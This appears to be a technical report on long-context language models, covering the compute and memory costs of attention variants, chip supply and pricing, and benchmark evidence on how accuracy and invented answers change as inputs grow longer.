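OpenAI may be moving in the same direction. γ is 4.8 for GPT-6.1 Sol, compared with 11.7 for GPT-6 Sol. The newer model takes one second longer at 50,000 tokens but two seconds less at 850,000.

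Waiting time is only an indirect measure of computation. A company could put more chips to work on longer prompts, which would make waiting time grow closer to linearly without reducing the computation. Epoch AI thinks it more likely that Anthropic has chosen a form of attention that needs less computation. If so, quadratic growth in prefill computation can't be what keeps Claude's window at 1 million tokens, although memory still could be.

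### Three cheaper forms of attention

**Sliding-window attention** lets each token attend only to the most recent w tokens. With w = 1,000 and a prompt of 1 million tokens, a layer makes about 1 billion comparisons instead of 500 billion. At 10 million tokens, it makes 10 billion instead of 50 trillion. The total grows in proportion to length, and the layer can delete keys and values that have left its window, so its cache stops growing.

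In exchange, the layer loses direct access to everything older. Information can still travel further if a token in one layer picks it up from 1,000 tokens back and a later token in the next layer picks it up from there. But every token on the way has to carry the information before it is clear whether a later question will need it. A clause on page 3 of a contract is likely to get lost if it only becomes relevant on page 300. Developers therefore usually combine such layers with others that have access to the whole text. OpenAI used sliding windows in gpt-oss, its models with public weights.

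**Linear attention** keeps a summary of fixed size in place of the growing cache. In full attention, the weight of each earlier token depends on an exponential function of how well its key k matches the current query q. Without the exponential, the output is a plain sum that the model can regroup:

Σ vᵢ (kᵢ · q) = (Σ vᵢ kᵢᵀ) q.

The bracket on the right no longer contains the query, so the model can store it as a table of numbers and add one product to it for each new token. The table stays the same size, and each token takes the same amount of work whether it follows a thousand others or a million.

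The cost is exact recall. Suppose all keys have length 1 and the model looks up the value it stored under key kⱼ. It gets

vⱼ + Σ vᵢ (kᵢ · kⱼ), summed over all i other than j.

The second part is interference from other tokens, and it disappears only if their keys are perpendicular to kⱼ. At most 128 keys of 128 numbers each can be mutually perpendicular, so a table that stores a million tokens can't return each one without interference. Newer versions reduce the interference by letting the model weaken or overwrite old entries, but the model then has to select which information to discard.

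Hybrid models keep some full-attention layers for precise lookup. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 have three linear-attention layers for every full-attention one, which cuts both the quadratic term and the growing part of the cache to a quarter. Because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the context length, a fourfold reduction allows only twice the context for the same number of comparisons. In the 10-million-token example above, attention would still take nearly two minutes at peak speed.

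**Sparse attention** lets each token attend to any earlier part of the text, but only to a limited number of tokens. A selection step gives every earlier token a rough score, and the model then applies normal attention to the highest-scoring ones. If it selects 2,000 tokens from a prompt of 1 million, the number of normal attention comparisons falls about 250-fold. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and GLM-5.3-Flash replace the full attention layers of earlier hybrids with sparse ones.

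The selection step can itself be quadratic, because it has to score all earlier tokens for each new one. If a rough score takes a fiftieth of the compute of a full comparison, the saving can't exceed fifty-fold, however long the text. The model also can't use what the selection step misses, and a task such as totalling every payment in a year of accounts may depend on more tokens than the model can select. Sparse attention by itself doesn't reduce the size of the cache either, since any token might be selected later.

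Subquadratic says it has also eliminated the quadratic growth in computation for selection. By its own figures, a layer of SubQ Savant needs 23 times less computation in prefill than full attention at 128,000 tokens, and 575 times less at 4 million. It reports that the first token arrives after 10.3 seconds at 1 million tokens and 45 seconds at 4 million, which is close to linear growth. Extending Sonnet 5's line to 4 million tokens gives 52 seconds, so the published times are plausible but not extraordinary. The times being compared also come from different models running on unknown numbers of chips.

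### How much the world's chips could serve

To estimate global supply, Epoch AI applied its formulas to the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 Blackwell chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. These chips provided about 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI adjusted the formulas to match 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same design as K2.6, and assumed that every reply had 1,000 tokens.

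| Input per request (tokens) | Output tokens per second, all Blackwell chips |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

From the first row to the last, the input becomes 16 times longer and a reply becomes 40 times as expensive. If the prefill times calculated earlier hold, supply would fall to about 9 million output tokens per second at 1 million tokens of input, and to about 90,000 at 10 million. The latter is only 90 replies per second for the whole world, so full attention over 10 million tokens could only be a niche product on these chips.

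Epoch AI expects this capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year for a model of fixed size. Computing power is growing at that rate and memory bandwidth is growing 4.1-fold a year, and the slower of the two sets the limit in the long run. Demand seems to be growing faster. The number of tokens Google processes has been rising about tenfold a year, and so has an outside estimate for all providers.

The level of demand is harder to estimate than its growth. Epoch AI assumed that all developers who use AI daily use as many tokens as Meta and Apple engineers use, or are permitted to use. Together, those developers would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. Supply is well above that range for short requests, but near the bottom of it for requests of 128,000 tokens. If demand started at 4 billion and grew tenfold a year while supply grew 3.4-fold, demand would exceed even the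 supply for short requests in about a year and a half.

There is little reason to be confident in such a date. The token counts mix large models with small ones that are far cheaper to run, and nobody outside the companies knows the proportions. Epoch AI also expects that if prices for large models rise, many users will switch to smaller ones, which keep getting better.

### Agents reread the same text

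The supply estimate treats each request as new, so the chips process the full input every time. But agents mostly resend text that the model has already processed. According to OpenRouter figures reported by Inc. Russia, more than 85% of agents' tokens are cached prompts, which the model rereads at each step. The figures reached the press through Andreessen Horowitz, an OpenRouter investor, and cover only one platform.

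Caching saves a great deal of computation but requires storing and moving more data. If an agent has 262,000 tokens of history and adds 1,000, the model needs to compare only the new tokens with what came before, which takes about 130 times fewer comparisons than processing everything again. But the server has to keep the cache in the meantime, and for a model like Kimi K2.6 it would take up 9 gigabytes per agent. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, long conversations force operators to move caches out of the chips' own memory into ordinary memory and solid-state drives.

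Newer chips have improved more at this kind of work than their arithmetic speed suggests. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates for Epoch AI how much agentic work all the AI chips sold so far could do, with the same example of 262,000 cached and about 1,000 new tokens. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, this capacity grew 4.6-fold, but peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic only 2.6-fold. A report in the Russian trade press, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1 for the growth in capacity and attributes most of the difference to the Blackwell chips, which provide 73% of the agentic capacity but half of the peak arithmetic speed.

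The estimate describes what the hardware could do with good software. When Epoch AI checked it against Kimi K3, the actual throughput of a GB300 was about half the calculated figure. Growth in capacity will probably slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year earlier, and if new sales keep growing at that rate, total capacity will eventually grow no faster than that. Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the capacity per chip of the H200, but Epoch AI expects the next generation, Vera Rubin, to raise it by a factor of only 2.2. Even growth of 4.6 times a year is less than half the apparent growth in demand.

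### What users pay

OpenAI still charges extra for long requests, but Anthropic no longer does. According to Epoch AI, an OpenAI request with more than 272,000 input tokens costs twice the normal rate for input, cached or new, and 1.5 times the normal rate for output.

If OpenAI's prices followed prefill time, they would rise gradually. Excluding the fixed delay, Terra's time per token is about 1.2 times as high at 272,000 tokens as at 100,000, and 2.1 times as high at 1 million. Doubling the price is therefore about right for a request that fills the window, but too much for one just over the threshold. OpenAI may have doubled the price partly to discourage long requests. Its coding agent, Codex, compacts its history before reaching 272,000 tokens, and senior employees have advised users against raising that limit.

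Long sessions can be expensive even at a flat price per token. In an example from Epoch AI, one agent step with Claude Opus 5 uses 100,000 cached tokens, 1,000 new tokens and 1,000 output tokens. It costs about 8 cents, including 5 cents for the cached tokens. With 900,000 cached tokens, the step costs 48 cents.

The cost of a whole session rises faster still. Suppose the history grows by 2,000 tokens per step. After 50 steps it is 100,000 tokens long, and the model has reread about 2.5 million cached tokens in total, for $1.25. After 500 steps it is 1 million tokens long, and the model has reread about 250 million, for $125. A session ten times as long costs a hundred times as much in cached input, even if attention is linear, because the model rereads the entire history at every step. Compaction avoids most of this expense at the risk of losing details.

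At the same prices, loading 10 million tokens would cost $62.50, and every later step would add $5 for rereading them. Some customers would pay that to search all of a company's records, but few would pay $5 a step for an agent that takes hundreds of steps. Such costs are one plausible reason Google never sold Gemini 1.5 Pro with the 10-million-token context it had tested. Requests of that length would have cost even more on the chips of early 2024.

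## Tests of how much of a long context models can use

Researchers test how much of a long context a model can use by lengthening the text while asking the same kind of question. How far the score falls depends heavily on the question, because some questions can be answered from one sentence of the text and others require nearly all of it.

### Four kinds of question

The simplest test hides one fact in a long text about other things. A million tokens of essays might contain the sentence "The spare key is under the blue flowerpot", and the model has to say where the spare key is. Researchers call this finding a needle in a haystack. Leading models were already near-perfect at it in 2025, when Chroma, a company that makes databases for AI applications, warned against reading much into those scores. The question usually shares words with the hidden sentence ("spare key" in the example), so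 a model can find the answer by matching words. Chroma tried needles that matched the question only in meaning, altered the surrounding text, and had models copy out long series of repeated words. It kept the tasks easy so that length would be the main difficulty, but the models still became less reliable as inputs grew. Chroma's report helped spread the name "context rot" for this decline.

MRCR, which OpenAI released, tests whether a model can tell similar passages apart. For example, a user in a long chat asks for a poem about rain eight times, with many other requests in between, then asks the model to repeat the fifth poem word for word. All eight poems are about rain, so the model also has to keep track of their order. Easier versions have two or four similar passages.

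GraphWalks, also from OpenAI, gives the model a long list of links between points, such as A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E and F→D. One type of question asks which points lie exactly two steps from A. The answer is D and E, but the model can't look for them until it has found B and C. Another type asks which points link directly to D. The answer is B and F. The usual score, F1, penalises both missing and wrong points. If the right answer has four points and the model lists three of them plus a wrong one, it scores 75%.

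Aggregation questions depend on the whole input. For example, a model might be given 5,000 dated customer messages and asked whether complaints were more common in May or June. No single message contains the answer, and a model that skips a tenth of them can get it wrong. The OOLong test includes questions of this kind. RULER, an older suite, combines 13 tasks that range from finding hidden facts to simple aggregation.

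### The length at 80% accuracy

Epoch AI used two tests to estimate an effective context length for each model: MRCR with two similar passages, and Fiction.liveBench, which asks questions about a story. For each model and test it fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of input length,

accuracy = a − b × log₁₀(length),

and calculated where the line crosses 80%:

L₈₀ = 10^((a − 80)/b).

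A model that scores 95% at 1,000 tokens and 85% at 10,000 loses 10 points with each tenfold increase in length, so its line crosses 80% half a step later, at about 32,000 tokens. Epoch AI then averaged the lengths from the two tests. Only 30 models had results on both, so for models with one result, Epoch AI estimated the missing length from the other test, although the two are only loosely related (R² of 0.37).

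| Model | Release | Window (tokens) | 80% length (tokens) | Share of window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, second version | September 2024 | 2 million | 6,900 | 0.3% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 200,000 | 19,600 | 10% |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 10 million | 464 | 0.005% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 1 million | 2,400 | 0.2% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 200,000 | 126,000 | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June version | June 2025 | 1 million | 877,000 | 88% |

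Epoch AI estimates that the best models' 80% length rose more than 250-fold in nine months. A line fitted to the models that were among the ten best at release gives a consistent rate of 3,000-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 200-fold to 20,000-fold. Over the eight and a half months of data, that interval corresponds to a rise of between 40-fold and nearly 1,000-fold.

The best 80% length actually rose 128-fold between the start and end of the period. The fitted line is steeper partly because nearly every model qualified under the ten-best rule at first, as happened with context windows. For example, Gemini 1.5 Flash counts as a leader with an 80% length of 76 tokens. The 128-fold rise also depends on the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without it, the best length in Epoch AI's full data is 142,000 tokens, for a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the rise is 21-fold.

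The lengths for individual models are also imprecise. Epoch AI's full data include two entries for Gemini 2.5 Pro with the same version date in March 2025, one at 123,000 tokens and the other at 14,000. Better models have flatter lines, so the length at which accuracy crosses 80% is harder to locate. If a model loses 5 points per tenfold increase in length, an error of 2 points in its accuracy changes the 80% length by a factor of 2.5. For the June version, Epoch AI also had to extrapolate, because Fiction.liveBench stops at 192,000 tokens.

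A harder question or a stricter accuracy standard shortens the effective length considerably. On MRCR with eight similar passages, the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 80% only at 8,000 tokens, about a hundredth of the length given for it in the table. In the worked example, the model's effective length falls from 32,000 tokens to 1,000 when the required accuracy rises from 80% to 95%.

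### Eight abilities up to a million tokens

Averaging two tests can't show which abilities decline with length. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight abilities separately on 26 models, with 6,438 questions in total. For seven of the abilities, the input length doubles repeatedly from 8,000 tokens to 1 million, though the code questions start at 32,000.

| Group | Ability | Task |
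|---|---|---|
| Basic | Retrieval | Reproduce one of eight similar passages (MRCR) |
| Basic | Aggregation | Combine facts from across the input (OOLong) |
| Basic | Reasoning | Follow links between points (GraphWalks) |
| Applied | Question answering | Pick out the passages that answer a question |
| Applied | Learning from examples | Classify a new item after many labelled ones |
| Applied | Code | Answer questions about a code base or repair it |
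| Applied | Memory | Recall details from long conversations |
| Holistic | Document analysis | Answer questions on real documents of fixed length (LongBench v2 and AA-LCR) |

ATLAS first turns each ability's scores at different lengths into one number, the area under the curve of score against length. If sᵢ is the score at length ℓᵢ, the result up to a maximum length L is

Σ (ℓᵢ₊₁ − ℓᵢ) × (sᵢ + sᵢ₊₁)/2 ÷ (L − 8,000).

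It then averages the abilities within each group and combines the three group scores B, C and S with a harmonic mean:

overall score = 3 ÷ (1/B + 1/C + 1/S).

One weak group lowers a harmonic mean more than an ordinary average. Scores of 90, 90 and 30 have a harmonic mean of 54 and an ordinary average of 70. The first step gives long inputs most of the weight because the gaps between lengths double each time. In the score up to 1 million tokens, inputs of about 256,000 tokens or more carry 82% of the weight.

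Extending the range from 128,000 tokens to 1 million lowered the overall score by 24.3% on average. The drop was smallest for Claude Opus 4.6 (8.5%) and largest for GLM-4.7 without reasoning (60.5%). Seven models moved by at least two places in the ranking, including GPT-5.2, which fell from fourth to eighth.

| Model | Window (tokens) | Score up to 128,000 | Score up to 1 million | Relative drop |
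|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | 77.1 | 70.5 | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 million | 77.8 | 68.5 | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 million | 73.4 | 63.2 | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 400,000 | 73.7 | 58.2 | 21.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 256,000 | 64.4 | 50.5 | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200,000 | 69.9 | 51.8 | 25.8% |
| GLM-4.7, no reasoning | 200,000 | 39.9 | 15.8 | 60.5% |

The average drop of 24.3% understates the effect of length because it includes the holistic score, which is the same in both ranges. The basic and applied group scores, which do depend on length, each fell by 32% on average. But some of that fall occurred because the test software cut out the middle of inputs that were too long for a model's window, which often made it impossible for the model to answer. Claude Opus 4.5, whose window ends at 200,000 tokens, lost 12 points between 128,000 and 256,000.

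Gemini 3.1 Pro can take in a million tokens, but its retrieval score also fell, from 85 to 50, when the range of input lengths was extended, while its score for learning from examples stayed at 98. Over the full range, GPT-5.2 similarly scored 47 for retrieval and 98 for learning from examples. Labelled examples repeat one another, so a model can miss many of them and still classify the new item correctly, whereas in MRCR only one of the eight passages is right. Code scores fell less than most, but some of the questions are multiple-choice, so guessing limits how far the score can fall.

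Huang and colleagues found that models with explicit reasoning generally lost less performance over longer inputs, but they caution that this is only a correlation. Three models appear in ATLAS both with and without reasoning, which allows a closer comparison. Reasoning raised the overall score of all three over both ranges, but it reduced the relative drop only for Kimi K2.5, from 32% to 27%. The drop grew from 20% to 23% for Qwen3.5 and from 25% to 31% for GLM-5. Reasoning therefore seems to improve answers at every length without reliably reducing the relative drop.

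ATLAS also gives a rough idea of progress since Epoch AI's estimate. On MRCR with eight similar passages, the best model of June 2025 scored above 80% only at 8,000 tokens. By May 2026, GPT-5.2 averaged 88% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85% over lengths up to 128,000 tokens, with two-thirds of the weight on the two longest lengths. This suggests that effective length on this harder version grew at least tenfold in under a year, which is a large gain but far less than 3,000-fold.

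### Agents in larger surroundings

In the tests so far, the model gets the whole text at once, but an agent has to decide what to read, and its context fills up with what it finds. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) measures how well agents perform when they have more to read. In one task, an agent goes through a university's course website and a student's email, then lists every final exam in a spreadsheet in chronological order. The researchers can add courses, announcements and irrelevant messages without changing the instructions.

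LOCA-bench defines the size of an agent's surroundings as the number of tokens the agent would read if it opened everything relevant. It has 15 tasks in seven sizes, from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, with five random variants of each task at each size, for a total of 525 cases. A script checks the final state of the files and databases, and the agent passes only if everything is right. The percentages below are for five of the seven models, all now about a year old.

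| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96 | 84 | 65 | 34 | 15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72 | 60 | 52 | 39 | 21 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64 | 40 | 36 | 21 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 79 | 61 | 45 | 11 | 7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 75 | 39 | 25 | 8 | 3 |

The average success rate across all seven models fell from 76% to 10%. Each model's percentage at a given length comes from 75 runs, so the order of the top three at 256,000 tokens (16, 13 and 11 successes) could be due to chance, but the overall fall is too large for that. Some models filled their context windows, and the software then dropped the oldest text. But Gemini 3 Flash, whose window of about a million tokens is four times the largest surroundings, still fell from 64% to 17%.

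Larger environments also give the agent more work to do. If an agent records each exam correctly 99% of the time, it gets a list of 10 exams entirely right in 90% of cases and a list of 100 in 37%, even with perfect memory. LOCA-bench doesn't separate this effect from a decline in how well the model handles its context. A version that kept the number of exams constant and added only irrelevant messages would come closer to separating the two.

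The records of the agents' actions show that agents made more tool calls as the environment grew, up to about 96,000 tokens. Beyond that size, most agents didn't increase their reading even though there was more to read, and the models that retrieved more text tended to do better. An agent may therefore score low because it never opened the file it needed, which a better memory for text already in the context wouldn't fix. Zeng and colleagues also saw agents forget earlier instructions and slightly change facts when copying them.

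### What developers report

Developers have published higher scores for newer models. NDTV Profit reports that Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, scored 95.2% on GraphWalks with inputs of 256,000 to 1 million tokens. If outside tests confirm this result, which is Google's own, following links through a very long list is close to a solved problem. However, the procedure for generating GraphWalks questions is public. Huang and colleagues used it to make questions at six new lengths, and a developer could use it to make any amount of practice material.

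Scores on MRCR's second version vary more than the makers' context window sizes would suggest. AI Central gives 78.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 at 1 million tokens and 26.3% for an unspecified Gemini model. The SoylentNews article gives 74.0% for GPT-5.5, which it calls the best, and 32.2% for Claude Opus 4.7. The newer Claude model may be worse at this task, or the two articles may report results for different context lengths or settings. The SoylentNews article also includes Subquadratic's claims that its first model scored 83% on this test and 92.1% on finding hidden facts in 12 million tokens.

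For its later model, SubQ Savant, Subquadratic reports 92.6% on RULER at 4 million tokens. It gives no scores for other models at that length, since most can't accept inputs that long. Huang and colleagues left RULER's aggregation tasks out of ATLAS because leading models already did too well on them, so scoring high on them is fairly easy, even at 4 million tokens. Subquadratic's announcement doesn't break the score down by task, so the average could also hide a serious weakness. If the 13 tasks count equally, a model that scored 100% on twelve and 4% on the last would average 92.6%.

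Even less evidence is available for Mirendil's Fern, which has a claimed window of 10 million tokens. *Mirendil 推出首款大模型 Fern 0.1，支持千万级上下文专注智能体开发* (杨, 2026) reported in October that the company had used RULER to check that the long context basically works and would publish full results later. The model was not yet open to the public.

### Why accuracy falls

One proposed cause is how models represent position. Rotary encoding rotates pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position, so how well two tokens match depends partly on the distance between them. In a common early setup, the slowest pair completes a turn about every 54,000 tokens. Training on texts of 4,000 tokens covers only the first 26 degrees of that turn, and greater distances produce angles that did not occur in training. Developers can slow the rotation and train further on longer texts,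 but the model then has to distinguish nearby positions by smaller differences in angle.

If unfamiliar angles were the main cause, accuracy should hold up to the trained length and then collapse. ATLAS shows collapses after 128,000 tokens, but for models with short windows they occur where the software began to cut the text. Accuracy also falls well inside the window. DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking accepts 130,000 tokens, but its success rate on LOCA-bench fell from 80% to 45% as the surroundings grew from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens. AI Central notes that models also tend to use the middle of a long input less well than its beginning and end. That pattern could come from the position encoding or from the training texts, where the most useful information for predicting the next token is often nearby.

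A second proposed cause is a shortage of long training texts. Most web documents are short, and few texts of any kind contain a sentence that depends on a detail from a million tokens earlier. Subquadratic says it trained Savant directly on sequences of several million tokens and credits this for the model's ability at such lengths. But Savant also uses a different form of attention, so we can't tell from its scores how much the training texts contributed. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained small models on long books, but the tests that followed were short, so those results don't settle the matter either. A clean experiment would train two otherwise identical models on different amounts of long text and compare them at a million tokens. The large laboratories could afford this, but there is little public evidence.

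The evidence for distraction is better. Attention gives each earlier token a share of the total, and irrelevant tokens take part of it. If one useful token has a match score that is higher by Δ than the scores of n irrelevant ones, it gets a share of

1 ÷ (1 + n × e^(−Δ)).

To get half the total attention, a relevant token needs a score lead of Δ = ln n over n irrelevant tokens, which is 6.9 for a thousand tokens and 13.8 for a million. Because the required lead grows slowly, a model can still find a sentence that is unlike the rest of a very long text. Similar passages are harder to distinguish because their scores are close to that of the right one, which shrinks the lead. MRCR can test this by changing the number of similar passages while keeping the length the same. The June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro did much worse with eight passages than with two. Since the inputs were equally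 long, neither position encoding nor a lack of long training texts explains that difference on its own.

These causes probably add to one another, and their relative importance matters for forecasts. Developers can make or collect more long training texts if a lack of them is the main problem, but if the main problem is similar passages, a tenfold longer context will often make it worse, because a company's records contain many drafts, near-duplicate contracts and outdated versions of the same policy.

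### From test scores to real work

Synthetic tests have answers that depend only on the text and that a program can check. This makes it easy to vary the length and compare models fairly, but the tests leave out much of what people do with long documents. A lawyer reading a case file, for example, has to decide which facts matter before anyone has asked about them, and may find that two witnesses disagree. Long summaries are also hard to score. Huang and colleagues left them out because word overlap is a poor measure of quality and the scores given by a model acting as judge depend on which version is used. According to AI Central, most models tested on HELMET, a benchmark from Princeton, got worse at summarising beyond 32,000 tokens.

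ATLAS shows how well scores on synthetic tests carry over to more realistic ones. Up to 128,000 tokens, the basic and applied group scores share 61% of their variance, so a model that is good at one is usually fairly good at the other. There are exceptions, such as Kimi K2.6, which scored only 36 on retrieval but came sixth on the applied tasks. Code scores are almost unrelated to retrieval scores. Their rank correlation across the 26 models is 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation, so a model's MRCR score is almost no help in judging how well it would work on a large code base.

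Errors also have different consequences in tests and in work. A model with 80% accuracy gets one question in five wrong, which is tolerable when a user can quickly check the answer against a cited page. Checking a claim that no other document in a collection mentions a particular payment takes far longer, because someone has to reread the collection.

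## Synthesising several long documents in one reading

Synthesis means combining several passages into an answer that none of them contains, whereas looking something up only requires finding one passage. The reader often can't know in advance which passages belong together. A text of 100,000 tokens, cut into passages of 250 tokens, has 400 passages and about 80,000 pairs. At 1 million tokens there are 4,000 passages and 8 million pairs. When a text is ten times longer, a search has ten times as many passages to check, but there are a hundred times as many possible links between two passages and a thousand times as many among three. Nearly all of these links are meaningless, but the reader needs some way to pick out the few that matter.

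### Three reports and one figure

Suppose a river floods a town and three organisations publish reports. The town council counts 1,240 damaged homes, the insurers' association counts 1,900 claims in the county, and the regional government counts 1,420 affected properties. A user gives a model all three reports and asks how many homes in the town were damaged.

The figures measure different things. In a footnote, the insurers put 570 of their claims outside the town, and elsewhere they mention 90 second claims for the same home, which leaves 1,240. The regional government included properties where only the garden or garage flooded. A table in its appendix lists 150 of these, which leaves 1,270. The best answer is about 1,240, with a remaining difference of 30 homes that nobody explains. To get there, a model has to

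1. find every relevant figure, including those in footnotes and appendices;
2. recognise that "damaged homes", "claims" and "affected properties" overlap;
3. compare the definitions, areas and dates behind the figures;
4. convert the figures to a common basis;
5. check whether one organisation copied its figure from another, since a copy confirms nothing;
6. report the remaining difference without inventing a reason for it.

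A model that misses the footnotes will report a large disagreement that doesn't exist. One that averages the three headline figures will produce 1,520, which isn't the result of any count.

### Tests on real documents

Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, built a test called AA-LCR from 234 real documents, mostly company reports, government consultations and legal texts, arranged in 30 sets of about 100,000 tokens each. Undergraduates wrote 100 questions that take several documents and several steps to answer, and tested them on weaker models to make sure they were hard. In the sample question, the model has to work out which company's operating income fell by 13.5% from the previous quarter, then give that company's adjusted EBITDA, a measure of profit. The answer is Equinix, with $901 million.

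Human testers with the same documents typically got 40% to 60% of the questions right at the first attempt, although each question was solved by at least one tester. In August 2025 the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 69%. On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1*, Kimi K3 leads with 88.7%, followed by Step 5 Preview (88.3%) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (86.3%).

Some of that 20-point gain may not come from better reading. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) corrected errors in the answer key and gave the grading model new instructions. The questions and answers have also been public for over a year, so newer models may have been trained on them. Mercor, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, lists a best score of 82.8% for the 100 public questions in *Long Context Reasoning (AA-LCR)* and 74.4% in *Long Context Reasoning (AA-LCR) Extended*, which adds 89 new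 tasks, though the new tasks may simply be harder. *100-LongBench* (2025) also objects that most such benchmarks don't separate skill with long texts from a model's general ability. A model that got better at arithmetic would score higher on AA-LCR even if it read no better. Asking the same questions with only the relevant pages attached would show how much of the remaining error comes from length.

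*LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) covers a much wider range of lengths, from 8,000 to 2 million words. Nearly 100 people with varied professional backgrounds contributed to its 503 multiple-choice questions, which cover single and multiple documents, long conversations, code, tables and learning from examples. Human experts got 53.7% right with 15 minutes per question. The best model that answered directly got 50.1%, and o1-preview, which reasoned first, got 57.7%. At 250 words a minute, a person reads fewer than 4,000 words in 15 minutes, less than half of the shortest text. The experts' score therefore measures how well people skim and search under time pressure, and is weak evidence of what they could do after a full reading.

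Models do much worse when an answer has to be complete. GDP.pdf, a test by Surge AI, uses 100 professional PDFs totalling 4,592 pages, and a model passes a task only if its answer meets every criterion set by experts. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 33.2%, according to Artificial Analysis. Each task has about 13 criteria, so a model with an independent 92% chance of meeting each one would pass about a third of the tasks. The documents average 46 pages, perhaps 15,000 to 30,000 tokens, so a longer context window would not have helped.

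### Accuracy and invented answers up to 200,000 tokens

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) is the largest public study of how models answer questions about documents. It used 172 billion tokens to test 35 models with public weights. Roig filled a database with invented facts and used templates to generate documents from it, so the right answer to every question was known in advance. Some questions need one document, and others need a count, sum or comparison across many. The rest are about people or details that appear nowhere in the documents, so any specific answer is made up.

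All 35 models answered questions on collections of 32,000 tokens. Of these, 26 were also tested on 128,000 tokens and 11 on 200,000. Roig ran each test eight times at each of four temperatures, a setting that controls how random the choice of the next token is. The table gives results in per cent for six models, each at its best temperature.

| Model | Accuracy at 32,000 | 128,000 | 200,000 | Invented answers at 32,000 | 128,000 | 200,000 |
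|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 97 | 87 | – | 1 | 3 | – |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 94 | 88 | 83 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| GLM 4.6 | 93 | 86 | 38 | 7 | 14 | 70 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 91 | 80 | 72 | 12 | 17 | 28 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87 | 64 | 62 | 28 | 39 | 43 |
| GLM 4.7 | 86 | 83 | 57 | 16 | 10 | 47 |

Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the 26 models lost a median of 10.4 points of accuracy. The losses ranged from 3 points for GLM 4.7 to 28 for Llama 3.3 70B, and the only model that improved was a very small one that got most questions wrong at both lengths. The 11 models also tested at 200,000 tokens lost an average of 23.9 points over the whole range. GLM 4.7 lost most of its accuracy only after 128,000 tokens, so high accuracy at one length does not reliably predict high accuracy at the next.

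Invented answers were more common at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000 in 19 of the 26 models. The lowest rate for any model rose from 1.2% to 3.2% between those lengths. It reached 10.3% at 200,000 tokens, partly because GLM 4.5 was not tested at that length. Across the same 11 models, the average rate was 24% at 32,000 tokens, 27% at 128,000 and 39% at 200,000.

Finding facts and not inventing them were fairly separate skills. At 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B both answered about 90% of single-document questions correctly, but GLM 4.5 Air invented answers to 3% of the trick questions, while Llama 3.1 70B did so for 50%. A test limited to facts in the documents would miss this difference.

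Longer inputs hurt performance most on questions that combine documents. Between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B fell from 93% to 61% on these questions and from 93% to 82% on single-document questions. As in LOCA-bench, part of that fall may reflect the extra work in a larger collection.

Temperature and hardware mattered less. A temperature of zero, which many companies choose for factual work, gave the best accuracy in 60% of the configurations, usually by a small margin. It also made models more likely to repeat themselves endlessly on long inputs. At 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B did so in 14% of its answers at temperature zero, compared with 2% at the highest temperature. Swapping Nvidia chips for AMD ones changed accuracy by less than a point in nearly every comparison.

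The study is less informative about the best models of late 2026, because Roig tested only open models, all from 2025 or earlier. Documents made from templates also resemble one another more than most real ones do, which probably makes them easier to mix up.

### Learning a language from one book

Google's best-known demonstration of a long context window used Kalamang, a language of New Guinea that hardly appears online. Google put a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences in Gemini 1.5's context, and reported that the model then translated about as well as a person who had studied the same material. If the model had learned the language from the grammar, this would have been an impressive synthesis, since translating one sentence can require a rule about word order from one chapter and a verb ending from another.

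*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) tested the book's translated examples and its explanations separately, giving each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model of the same family. The scores below measure overlap with a correct translation on a scale up to 100.

| Text in the prompt | Approximate length (words) | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
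|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Examples with word-by-word analysis | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Small selection of examples | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

Giving the model the whole book instead of the better of the two example sets raised its score by only 0.7 points when translating into Kalamang and lowered it by 0.3 when translating into English. Aycock and colleagues found much the same for Nepali and Guarani. They also trained a small translation model on the Kalamang examples, which came within 0.2 points of Gemini with the whole book when translating into Kalamang.

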